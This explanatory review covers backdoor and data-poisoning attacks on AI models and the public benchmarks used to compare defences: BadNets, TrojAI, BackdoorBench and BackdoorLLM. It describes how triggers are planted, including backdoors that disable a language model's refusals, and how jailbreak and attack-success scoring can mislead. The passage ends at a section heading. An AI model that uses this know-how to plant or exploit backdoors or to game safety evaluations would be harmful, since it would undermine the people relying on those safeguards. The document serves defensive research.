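# Public attack benchmarks as a guide to AI backdoor risk and defence research

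## What backdoor attacks and attack benchmarks are

A backdoor attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) model plants hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called a trigger. The trigger may be a word in a prompt, a patch in an image or a topic of conversation. Without it, the model works as its user expects, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Some researchers say "trojan" instead of "backdoor".

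Since 2017, computer scientists have devised dozens of these attacks and dozens of defences. They also publish attack benchmarks, which are standard sets of attacks, models, data and scoring rules for testing different defences under the same conditions. The usual argument for publishing them is that they let defenders compare methods, direct research towards what works, and alert developers and policymakers to a danger. Whether that argument holds depends a good deal on what the benchmarks measure.

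### A stop sign with a yellow square

The standard illustration of a backdoor attack uses road signs. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that learns to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs. An attacker who can reach the training data adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them and labels each one "speed limit sign". The classifier learns to read signs from the ordinary pictures, but it also learns from the altered ones that a yellow square means a speed limit. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, extended the example to self-driving cars on an early web page for its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)* programme.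 If a car relied on this classifier, anyone could make it run a stop sign by putting a sticky note on the sign.

Data poisoning means placing altered examples in training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The poisoning rate is the share of the data that the attacker has altered. The trigger should be rare, because if yellow squares were common on street signs, the classifier would fail in ordinary use and somebody would investigate. The trigger doesn't have to be artificial. IARPA's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, a later page for the same programme, describes a hypothetical model that separates soldiers from civilians by their clothing, and an attacker who has taught it to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

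A little notation makes the idea exact. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, write x for a clean input, r for the trigger and x ⊕ r for the input with the trigger mixed in. If y is the correct answer for x and t is the answer the attacker wants, a successfully backdoored model f behaves like this:

- f(x) = y
- f(x ⊕ r) = t

For an image, the ⊕ operation changes only the pixels that the trigger covers. Each of them becomes (1 − α) times its old value plus α times the trigger's value, so α = 1 gives an opaque sticker and a small α gives a faint tint. For a model that writes text, x is a prompt, and y and t are whole responses, as in *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024). In both cases, the attacker trains the model to minimise the error on x ⊕ r measured against t, plus λ times the error on x measured against y, where λ sets the balance between the two errors. The second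 term makes the backdoor hard to notice because it keeps the model working well on inputs without the trigger.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers score an attack with two numbers, one for each half of that goal. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

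A hypothetical classifier sorts road signs into three categories (stop, speed limit and warning), and its test set has 100 pictures of each. The model correctly classifies 95 stop signs, 93 speed-limit signs and 91 warning signs, so its clean accuracy is 279 out of 300, or 93%. A second test adds a yellow square to each of the 100 stop signs. The model classifies 92 of them as speed-limit signs, 5 as stop signs and 3 as warning signs, so the ASR is 92%. The second test excludes the speed-limit pictures because the model would classify most of them as speed-limit signs with or without the square.

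*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model still labels correctly. In this example it is 5%. The measure is useful because a defence can stop the model from answering "speed limit" and still leave it unable to recognise the stop sign.

An ASR should also be compared with the error rate of a classifier trained without the backdoor. Suppose such a classifier misclassifies 4 of the 100 stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs because the sticker obscures the sign. Then the backdoor accounts for 88 percentage points of the 92% ASR.

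The road-sign example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks. The experiment used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and three triggers the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The network without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images. The three backdoored networks averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, and they classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the stop signs with triggers as speed-limit signs. The team then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

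In a variant where the attacker wanted any wrong answer, the yellow square cut the backdoored network's accuracy to 1.3%. But it also cut the honestly trained network's accuracy from 90% to 82%, so the sticker itself caused some of the errors. With the bomb as trigger, the backdoored network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the honestly trained network. The average accuracy on clean images doesn't show this drop, but a user who checked each category separately might well have noticed it.

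### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and plain errors

Several other failures look like backdoors. One is the adversarial example, an input altered to make a model misread it. The attacker finds the alteration after training, by searching for weaknesses in a model that nobody has tampered with. Gu and colleagues call adversarial examples "bugs in non-malicious models". Stickers can also fool a stop-sign classifier that has no backdoor, but the pattern on the sticker then depends on the model's weaknesses. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose any pattern, including one that passers-by would ignore.

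A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce material its developers trained it to refuse. It requires no access to the training process. An attacker can combine the two by planting a backdoor that switches off the model's refusals, which is one of the behaviours Li and colleagues test. A plain error is a mistake that no attacker planned or provoked, as when a classifier trained on too few night-time pictures misreads signs in the dark.

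These cases differ mostly in their history, which someone who holds only the finished model cannot see. A patch that flips a model's answer may be a planted trigger or an adversarial example, and the behaviour alone may not show which. This caused trouble in TrojAI, where teams competed to build detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes false alarms as a major problem throughout, often because a detector had picked up ordinary misclassification. The organisers therefore tried to build test models that were accurate and fairly resistant to adversarial examples. This made the planted backdoors easier to identify, but buyers of real models don't have that help.

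Some models also learn trigger-like behaviour from ordinary data, without an attacker, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. The TrojAI teams call these natural trojans. They make the distinction even less clear, because an attacker could exploit one without having planted it.

### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, wants and can access, and what the defender can inspect. Four attack routes recur in backdoor research.

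The weakest attacker has no control over training and can only poison data, by slipping altered examples into a dataset that someone else will train on. IARPA considers this attack plausible because developers rely on vast public datasets that are impractical to secure or monitor.

A stronger attacker trains a complete model and uploads it to a public repository, where a user downloads it and adapts it to a new task. Li and colleagues name Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, as an example of such a repository. The adaptation may weaken the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign network to read Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a network retrained from a clean original scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor survived, but the trigger now lowered accuracy by about 13 points, whereas it had made the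 original backdoored network fail almost completely.

With outsourced training, the user sends a model design and a dataset to a contractor and gets back a trained model. The user tests it on held-back data and accepts it if the accuracy reaches an agreed level. A dishonest contractor can change anything about the training as long as the model passes that test. Language models have made both kinds of dependence more common. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2025) observe in *A survey of recent backdoor attacks and defenses in Large Language Models* that many users lack the computing power to train their own model and have to use an open one or hire someone.

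The last route is an insider who has legitimate access to the data, the code or the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Reese and colleagues take this risk seriously, although the incidents they cite are mostly thefts of trade secrets rather than tampering.

An ASR measured in one of these situations is a poor guide to another. A 95% ASR from an attack that needs full control of training is little evidence that someone who can only edit a handful of web pages is a threat. Defenders' access varies as much. A company that trains its own model can search the data for poisoned examples, whereas TrojAI concentrated on users who receive a finished model and may never see its training data.

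### From single attacks to benchmarks

IARPA held its first meeting for prospective TrojAI teams in February 2019, and the programme began work in 2020. The first common tools appeared around then. In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) released open software that generates poisoned datasets and backdoored models in bulk. As a trial, they ran Neural Cleanse, a defence that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model, on their own backdoored digit classifiers, and it flagged about 18% of them. *TrojanZoo* followed with 8 attacks and 14 defences for image classifiers, and *BackdoorBench* later included 20 attacks and 32 defences. TrojAI added text classifiers in 2021 but could not turn to large language models until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. *BackdoorLLM* provided a common set of attacks for models that write text.

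These projects differ in scale but have much the same parts: a stated or implied threat model, attacks that fit it, models to attack, and data to train and test those models on. Wu and colleagues, for example, use four image datasets and four network designs, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%.

The metrics depend on the kind of defence. Mitigation tries to remove a backdoor or block its effect, so the natural measures are how far the ASR falls and how much clean accuracy the model loses. Detection only decides whether a model has a backdoor. A common score is ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0.

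The designers must also decide whether to publish the test. TrojAI used a sequestered test: competitors submitted software, NIST ran it on models they had never seen, and a public leaderboard showed the scores. This makes it hard to tune a detector to the answers or to solve the task by hand. But Pang and colleagues point out that outsiders who do not know which attacks were used on the test models cannot work out which attack defeats a given defence, or try an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. An open toolkit permits both, but it also lets the inventor of a defence tune it to the attacks that will be used to judge it.

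### The argument in four claims

The case for publishing attack benchmarks comes down to four claims:

1. Common tests make defences comparable.
2. Comparison steers research towards defences that work.
3. Public results inform developers and policymakers.
4. High attack success shows real danger.

Toolkit builders make the first claim, and they are responding to a real problem. Pang and colleagues cite two well-known attacks whose inventors tested them with different triggers, datasets and networks, so the results could not be compared directly. Wu and colleagues say the lack of a standard has led to unfair comparisons and even false conclusions.

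They also make the second claim, arguing that without a benchmark the field can hardly plan its "future development roadmap". Reese and colleagues likewise credit TrojAI with fostering new detection and mitigation methods. This claim requires more than the first, because researchers have to respond to the scores and the methods that score well have to keep working outside the benchmark.

The third claim comes mainly from the sponsors of TrojAI. Reese and colleagues write that the programme helped turn AI trojans from an academic curiosity into "a recognized national security concern", and they make recommendations to organisations that deploy AI.

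Papers tend to infer claim 4 from their results. Li and colleagues report that triggers sharply raised the rate at which their language models gave harmful answers, and conclude that this "underscores the threat" from data poisoning even to relatively well-aligned models. Gu and colleagues describe their attacks as practical based on case studies. But the ASR measures only how often an attack works once the backdoor is in the model and the trigger is in the input. The invented classifier's 92% doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to get that far, or whether anyone would want to.

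Claim 3 can therefore be true even if claim 4 is false. The TrojAI report, for example, describes a national security concern but also says that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". A government buyer can still learn from TrojAI's results that no method guarantees a model free of backdoors, and can then ask suppliers where their training data came from. Knowing the limits of defences is useful even if nobody has yet attacked a deployed system this way. Official concern is poor evidence for claim 4, because the officials may have got it from the benchmarks.

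## Comparing defences under the same conditions

The first claim is that common tests make defences comparable. This matters because changing the data, network, trigger or poisoning rate can alter a result more than the defence does.

Defence results are hard to compare unless the poisoning rate is the same, because the rate strongly affects how well an attack works in the first place. In *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, Wu, Chen and colleagues report results for the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, using a small white patch as the trigger. With no defence, the attack success rate (ASR) was 1.2% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 50.1% at 0.5%, 74.7% at 1% and 95.0% at 10%. A defence tested at a poisoning rate of 0.1% could therefore do nothing and still show an ASR of about 1%, while one that brings the ASR down to 5% at a poisoning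 rate of 10% has stopped nearly all of a working attack.

The choice of trigger matters too. At the same 0.1% rate, an attack called Blended, which lays a faint picture over the whole image, reached 56.1%. The choice of network also matters. Wu and colleagues found that BadNets and three other attacks failed to plant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3, although PreAct-ResNet18 was easy to backdoor under the same training recipe. Any defence would therefore look good against those attacks on EfficientNet-B3.

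Defenders' resources also vary. Many defences retrain a suspect network on pictures the defender knows are clean. BackdoorBench allows them 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10. A team that uses twice as many is solving an easier problem, and its score doesn't show how much the extra pictures helped.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), though they compared attacks, not defences. They ran published poisoning and backdoor attacks under the same conditions and found that the attacks' reported success rates depended heavily on details of the test. For example, some attacks had been tested only on networks trained without data augmentation, the routine practice of flipping and cropping training images, and were less successful when the team added it. The team proposed standard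 benchmarks in response.

### How BackdoorBench runs a test

BackdoorBench applies the same idea to defences. Its 2022 edition ran 8 attacks against 9 defences in four steps.

The first step is to prepare the data and choose a network. The benchmark uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 categories), a set of German traffic signs (43 categories), and Tiny ImageNet (200 categories). It trains five network designs, all without the usual tricks for raising accuracy. PreAct-ResNet18, for instance, reaches a clean accuracy of 93.9% on CIFAR-10 but only 57.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

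Next, for the six of the eight attacks that only poison data, the software adds the trigger to some training pictures, changes their labels if the attack requires it, and trains a network on the result. In the other two, the attacker controls the whole training process. Every attack is meant to make the network assign all triggered pictures to a single category. The five poisoning rates correspond to between 50 and 5,000 altered pictures for CIFAR-10.

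The software then runs the defence. Some defences receive the poisoned dataset and try to train a safe network from it. Others receive the finished network along with the 5% of clean pictures and try to repair it.

The last step is scoring, with clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy. The 2024 edition by Wu and colleagues also uses the defence effectiveness rate (DER), which combines the two main measures:

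DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that removes the backdoor completely without reducing clean accuracy scores close to 1. The formula gives equal weight to a point of ASR and a point of accuracy, which few users would do. A defence that cut the ASR from 100% to 0% and the clean accuracy from 80% to 3% would score 0.615, higher than a defence that changes nothing, even though the network would be useless.

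The 2022 edition covers 8,000 evaluations. It includes 8 attacks, each tested with 9 defences and once with none, at 5 poisoning rates on 4 datasets and 5 networks, so 800 of the evaluations involve no defence. The 2024 edition reports results for 12 of its 20 attacks and 16 of its 32 defences. It adds newer networks, including a vision transformer, a design that has become common for large image models. It reports 11,492 evaluations out of a full grid of 15,360, so about a quarter of the combinations are missing. Some of these are impossible because an attack that alters only pictures from one category can't poison more of the data than that category contains.

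BackdoorBench is mostly about images. OpenBackdoor, a separate toolkit, does a similar job for text classifiers, and BackdoorLLM also compares defences.

On PreAct-ResNet18 at a 5% poisoning rate, most defences reduced the ASR without much loss of clean accuracy. In the 2024 edition, however, most defences scored far worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three simpler datasets. They were also worse at restoring the correct answer when there were many categories. The age of an attack was a poor guide to its difficulty. BadNets and Blended both date from 2017, but most defences dealt easily with BadNets, while Blended resisted most of them on all four datasets.

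### When two defences change places

The 2022 supplement has a clear case of a ranking that reverses, between two defences that work on different principles. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) relies on the observation that networks learn poisoned pictures faster than clean ones. It picks out the 1% of the training set that the network learns fastest, then trains the network to forget those pictures. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) works on a network that has already been trained. It changes the weights slightly, finds the neurons (the network's basic computing units) that react most, and removes them.

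The figures below are for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate. The Input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each picture. The DER values come from applying the formula above to the other figures.

| Attack | Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | None | 91.3% | 95.0% | – |
| BadNets | ABL | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.93 |
| BadNets | ANP | 86.9% | 8.1% | 0.91 |
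| Input-aware | None | 90.9% | 89.2% | – |
| Input-aware | ABL | 78.6% | 93.3% | 0.44 |
| Input-aware | ANP | 90.6% | 2.4% | 0.93 |

ABL is slightly ahead against BadNets, but against Input-aware it makes the model worse, raising the ASR and lowering the accuracy. This is plausibly because a network learns one fixed patch very quickly but needs longer to learn thousands of different triggers, so the poisoned pictures no longer stand out.

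This pairing is a little artificial, though, because ABL is a training method, so the defender must control training, while Input-aware assumes that the attacker does. BackdoorBench tests every attack against every defence, including pairs with incompatible threat models. Common conditions make the numbers comparable, but someone still has to check whether a given pairing could arise in practice.

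The ranking of defences can also change with the network. When Wu and colleagues repeated the BadNets test on an older design called VGG-19, ABL left the ASR at 90.5%, compared with 0.0% on PreAct-ResNet18. They couldn't run ANP because it relies on a component that their version of VGG-19 lacked. On a vision transformer, ABL left the Blended attack with an ASR of 99.8%. Fine-tuning, which means training the network further on clean pictures, cut the ASR of the same attack from 99.7% to 7.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 41.4%.

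Without a defence, the ASR generally rose with the poisoning rate. Surprisingly, with some defences in place, it rose and then dropped sharply as the rate increased. Wu and colleagues investigated this using the label-consistent attack, which leaves the labels of the poisoned pictures correct. At a 5% rate, the 500 pictures that ABL singled out as suspicious were all clean, so it had no poisoned pictures to make the network forget. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned.

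Fine-tuning also worked better at 10% poisoning than at 5%, but for a different reason. At 5%, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the defender's clean pictures correctly, so further training on them hardly changed it. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and Wu and colleagues think the extra training then changed the network enough to disturb the backdoor. A team that tested only at 10% would report that fine-tuning is a good defence, but an attacker could defeat it by poisoning less of the data.

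Chance also affects the comparison, because the main results come from a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. When Wu and colleagues repeated the poisoning-rate tests with five seeds, the general trends held. But ABL's results at low rates varied a lot, and so did those of Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse first checks whether the network has a backdoor and repairs it only if it finds one, so a small difference in the first step can determine whether the network is repaired at all.

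### What researchers choose to test

If results depend so heavily on the setup, it matters which setups researchers use. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor-defence papers published between 2018 and 2025 and recorded the datasets, attacks, networks and metrics in each. All but two of the papers came from nine leading conferences on AI and computer security.

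The typical paper tests a defence on three datasets, with one to three types of network and one to five attacks, and compares it with five or six other defences. CIFAR-10 is by far the most popular dataset. Abad and colleagues say in their introduction that more than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. In their conclusion they make the much stronger claim that 73% used only these two. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories and is closer to what a real image classifier has to handle. Most of the networks belong to the ResNet family.

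The attacks, and the defences that researchers use for comparison, are mostly old. BadNets and Blended are the most common attacks, and none of the five most popular is newer than 2021. Clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels and so look normal to a person checking the data, are rare. About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker.

The choice of metrics is harder to excuse. About 65% of the papers at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences report the ASR, but only 48% and 39% report clean accuracy. Some of the gap is probably due to papers on detectors, which don't alter the model and so can't reduce its accuracy. For mitigation, the ASR alone is weak evidence that a defence works. In the team's own tests on CIFAR-100 at a 1% poisoning rate, a defence called AIBD had the lowest average ASR, 0.1%, but its average clean accuracy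 was only 2.9% because it had removed the backdoor by destroying the classifier.

Only about 5% of the papers report how long the defence takes to run, and most don't discuss how it affects a model that has no backdoor. Yet most models that a cautious company checks will presumably be clean, so this effect may matter more to the company than the attack success rate. Averaged over four networks, clean accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 was about 80% without a defence. It fell to 68.3% with neural attention distillation (NAD), which fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean data and then uses the copy to retrain the original, and to 39.6% with another defence, I-BAU.

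### How far the results moved

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. They used 16 defences (15 by another count in the same paper), 5 attacks, 4 networks and 3 datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, plus a control with no poison. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing.

The dataset affected the results most. The table shows average results at a 5% poisoning rate for NAD and for Metasift, which is designed to pick out a clean subset of the training data.

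| Defence | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Metasift | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |

On CIFAR-100, NAD was one of the two best defences overall and Metasift was nearly useless. On ImageNet-1K, Metasift was the only defence that kept clean accuracy high and the attack success rate low, while NAD left a network that did no better than random guessing.

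NAD's 50% ASR on ImageNet-1K shows how an average can mislead. NAD scored the same 50% when the data contained no poison, so the figure can't be measuring a backdoor. Many of the networks had probably collapsed, giving the same answer for every picture. Such a network has an ASR of 100% if that answer is the attacker's target and 0% if it isn't.

The ranking of defences by ASR also changed with the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-100 at a 5% rate, CBD, a training method meant to stop the network relying on the trigger, had an average ASR of 13.2%, compared with 20.5% for NAD. At 20%, CBD had 37.8% and NAD had 25.0%. NAD had better clean accuracy at both rates, by 15 points at 5% and 21 points at 20%.

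Comparing rates in this way needs care because the averages don't always include the same attacks. One of the five, Narcissus, is a clean-label attack and can poison only pictures from its target category. In CIFAR-100 one category is 1% of the data, so the averages at 5% and 20% can't include Narcissus, which is among the hardest attacks to stop. NAD's average ASR fell from 33.2% at a 1% rate to 20.5% at 5%, and at least some of that improvement probably comes from excluding Narcissus.

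Results also depended on the network and the trigger. Trap and Replace, a defence that tries to confine the backdoor to a replaceable part of the network, reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-100 to about 7% on the DenseNet-121 network but only to about 51% on a vision transformer. The defences NAD and PDB cut the ASR of simple local triggers on CIFAR-100 to 1% or less, with clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Against Narcissus, the defences with the lowest ASR reduced clean accuracy to single digits.

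Abad and colleagues also tried to measure how steady each defence is across datasets. For each experiment, they calculated the average distance of the datasets' ASRs from their mean, so a lower score means a steadier defence. For example, ASRs of 10%, 20% and 60% have a mean of 30% and lie 20, 10 and 30 points from it, which gives a score of 20. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB scored best. But on ImageNet-1K, I-BAU left a clean accuracy of about 2% and Trap and Replace about 15%, and PDB didn't finish. A defence that reliably ruins the model can have a very steady ASR, and this score, like an ASR reported alone, doesn't reveal the damage.

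One run may not be enough to compare defences, even with an identical setup. The team repeated one test ten times, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with a 0.5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of all the defences tested. Small differences between single runs, which papers often use to claim an improvement, are therefore weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

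These results are an imperfect measure of the defences themselves. The team left every defence at the default settings in its published code, and admits that this probably made several of them look worse than they are. NAD's collapse on ImageNet-1K and Metasift's failure on CIFAR-100 may be due as much to the defaults as to the methods. Some attacks were also weak. WaNet, which bends the image slightly, had an ASR below 50% on every network on CIFAR-100 before any defence was applied, so a low ASR afterwards is weaker evidence that a defence works. The comparison still shows that a defence that looks good in one setup can fail in the next, and that its published score does little to predict this.

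### Tuning a defence to the test

Once researchers know the datasets, networks and attacks in a standard test, they can adjust a defence until it does well on them, whether or not it does well elsewhere. This can happen unintentionally, as when a team tries twenty versions of a method on CIFAR-10 and publishes the best. Abad and colleagues suspect that the narrow choice of datasets and networks has already produced overfitted defences, and TrojAI's organisers met a similar problem with detectors.

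ABL and ANP each have a setting that the user must choose, and changing one of these can be enough to reverse their ranking. At the benchmark's standard settings, ABL led against BadNets with a DER of 0.93 to ANP's 0.91. Raising ANP's pruning threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 lifts its DER to 0.94 and puts it ahead. Changing ABL's setting from 0.5 to 0.1 lifts ABL to 0.95, and it leads again. With margins this small, a ranking mostly reflects how carefully each defence was tuned.

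The result against Input-aware is more robust. Wu and colleagues tried five settings for each defence, and ANP had a lower ASR than ABL whichever settings are compared. ANP's ASR stayed between 2.4% and 8.6%, while ABL's ranged from 25.1% to 100%, and the 25.1% came with a clean accuracy of only 49.4%.

BackdoorBench deals with tuning by fixing each method's settings. Where a method's inventors recommended values, Wu and colleagues used them. Otherwise they looked for values that reproduced the published results and kept them for all the other tests. They make a good argument that searching for the best settings in every test would take a lot of computation and would be unrealistic, because a real defender doesn't know which attack to tune against. Fixing the settings means the benchmark measures a method together with its defaults, which is closer to what a user would get, but a good method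 with poor defaults can score badly.

The usual reply to the worry about overfitting is that an open benchmark can change. Anyone can add a dataset, a network or an attack to BackdoorBench, or download its poisoned data and backdoored models from its website to test new defences. The 2024 edition shows that this works to some extent. It added the vision transformer, a design that many of the defences had never been tested on, so a method tuned to the old grid has no special advantage on the new part.

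Computing time limits these comparisons. Abad and colleagues used up a full year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer, and some ImageNet-1K runs still failed after 10 or 24 hours. Most teams don't have the computing time to do this for every new defence, so they run a few less demanding tests, which everybody has already tuned to. Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results that new papers could cite instead of running everything again. That would save a lot of computing, but it would also give the chosen baselines even more influence over what researchers build.

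The first claim is therefore true in a limited form. Common tests make defences comparable, and the reversals described here would have been very hard to find by reading separate papers. However, the results only support comparisons within the tested setup. On CIFAR-10, with PreAct-ResNet18, 10% poisoning and the tested settings, ANP stops Input-aware far better than ABL does, but this doesn't show that ANP is the better defence in general. A company with a different network or much larger images would have to rerun the test on its own system, which it could do with the benchmark's code.

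## Measuring backdoors in models that write text

BackdoorBench is easy to score because an image classifier picks one label from a fixed list. A model that writes text can answer the same prompt in thousands of ways, several of them acceptable, so researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack before calculating an ASR.

The rule for counting an attack as successful depends on the attacker's goal. If the backdoor is meant to make the model useless, the attack succeeds when the model refuses a reasonable request. If it is meant to switch off the model's safety training, the attack succeeds when the model helps with a harmful request. Other attackers want the model to give a slanted opinion or a wrong step in a chain of reasoning. All of these goals have borderline cases, such as a model that agrees to a harmful request and then writes nothing useful.

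### Keywords and judge models

The cheapest method is to search responses for stock refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a typical version, which counts a response as a successful jailbreak if it has at least ten characters, doesn't begin with an error message and contains none of 30 common refusal phrases. This costs nothing, even for 215,000 responses, and always gives the same result. But it misclassifies responses that comply while using one of the phrases, and refusals that use none of them. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to write an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model warned parents about the danger instead, but phrase matching counted the warning as a successful attack because it contained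 no stock refusal.

The same mistake has the opposite effect when the attacker wants refusals, because each refusal the scorer misses lowers the ASR and makes the defence look more effective than it is. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with a backdoor that makes it produce one fixed apology. Switching off 32 of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, cut the share of triggered prompts that got the exact apology from nearly 100% to 65%. However, 58 of the 256 outputs were variants such as "We are sorry", and the ASR was about 99% when every kind of refusal was counted.

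A second defence, which subtracts a pattern associated with the backdoor from the model's internal activity, seemed to remove 95% of the problem. But the treated model gave good answers to only 30.5% of triggered prompts, compared with the model's normal rate of 65.6%. By that measure, the defence restored 46% of the good answers.

The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that reads the response and decides whether the attack worked. It handles unusual wording better. The LessWrong author labelled 280 outputs by hand and, after reviewing the disagreements, put the judge's accuracy at 95.4% and that of the hand labels at 96.1%. Judges make other mistakes, though, especially when a response is on the right topic but doesn't answer the request. In tests by Davis and colleagues, one model was asked how to mine cryptocurrency secretly on hacked devices. It began with "Certainly"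 and then explained how to investigate a hacked wallet, and the judge counted this as a jailbreak.

Such errors can dominate the results. When Davis and colleagues changed only the judge, the measured ASR of one jailbreak attack ranged from 6% to 88%. Their three judges were fairly small models, and larger ones might disagree less. Davis and colleagues propose asking the judge to guess the request from the response alone, then checking whether this guess matches the real request better than several decoys do. This method reduced the range to 12 percentage points, but it misses some real jailbreaks.

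Comparisons with human labels also give mixed results. *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks* (2024) tested six common scoring methods, which agreed with the human majority in 66% to 88% of cases. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a judge agreed with two human raters on 92 of 97 responses, and all five errors were safe responses that it counted as successful attacks. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) used 2,000 hand-labelled responses and found that a judge agreed with people more often when its prompt listed the kinds of content that count as harmful.

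Tests for slanted opinions can be circular. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trained backdoored models on generated passages that a sentiment classifier had rated strongly positive or strongly negative, then used the same classifier to score the results. A high score may partly show that the model has learned to write the kind of text this classifier rates strongly.

### What BackdoorLLM tests

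BackdoorLLM is the broadest attempt so far to apply common tests to backdoors in text generation. The version Li and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, covers more than 200 experiments with eight attacks. The attackers have seven goals: refusals, jailbreaks, slanted opinions, toxic text, biased text, wrong mathematical reasoning and, for comparison with older work, wrong sentiment labels. The paper doesn't state how the team scored refusals or jailbreaks, so it is hard to tell which of the errors above affect its figures.

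The attacks fall into four classes, which assume very different access.

| Attack class | What the attacker changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (five attacks) | Examples used to fine-tune the model | Training data, and usually control of training |
| Weight editing (BadEdit) | Selected weights in a finished model | Weights and internal workings |
| Hidden-state attack (TA²) | The model's internal activity as it runs | Weights and internal workings |
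| Corrupted reasoning examples (BadChain) | Worked examples in the prompt | The prompt, but no training data or weights |

The five data-poisoning attacks differ mainly in their triggers. BadNets uses a made-up word, VPI uses a phrase naming a topic, and Sleeper uses a phrase giving the year. MTBA uses one of these triggers at a time, and CTBA uses all three together. Li and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant the backdoors in four models. The table gives the average ASR over the five attacks, recalculated from the individual results because a few of the published averages are wrong.

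| Model | Slanted opinion: no trigger | With trigger | Refusal: no trigger | With trigger | Jailbreak: no trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.0% | 33.2% | 1.4% | 84.1% | 34.0% | 84.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.1% | 57.2% | 1.0% | 90.1% | 10.3% | 89.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.9% | 48.8% | 0.3% | 82.1% | 36.0% | 84.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.1% | 53.3% | 0.3% | 85.3% | 57.6% | 88.9% |

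The refusal backdoors are the clearest success, because the models almost never refused ordinary requests without the trigger. Slanting opinions was harder, and success depended on the trigger. BadNets reached 65% to 92%, while Sleeper never got above 14%. Li and colleagues suspect that a year isn't distinctive enough to serve as a trigger, but the same trigger produced refusals 93% of the time in Llama-2-13B, so this can't be the whole explanation.

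Small differences in the jailbreak results mean little because the test set had only 120 requests, which gives an ASR near 85% a margin of error of about 6 points. The attacks also use more poisoned data than the term "data poisoning" suggests. In the jailbreak experiment that the paper describes in detail, half of the 800 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. This is realistic for an attacker who trains and uploads a model, but not for one who slips a few pages into somebody else's data.

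### The no-trigger baseline

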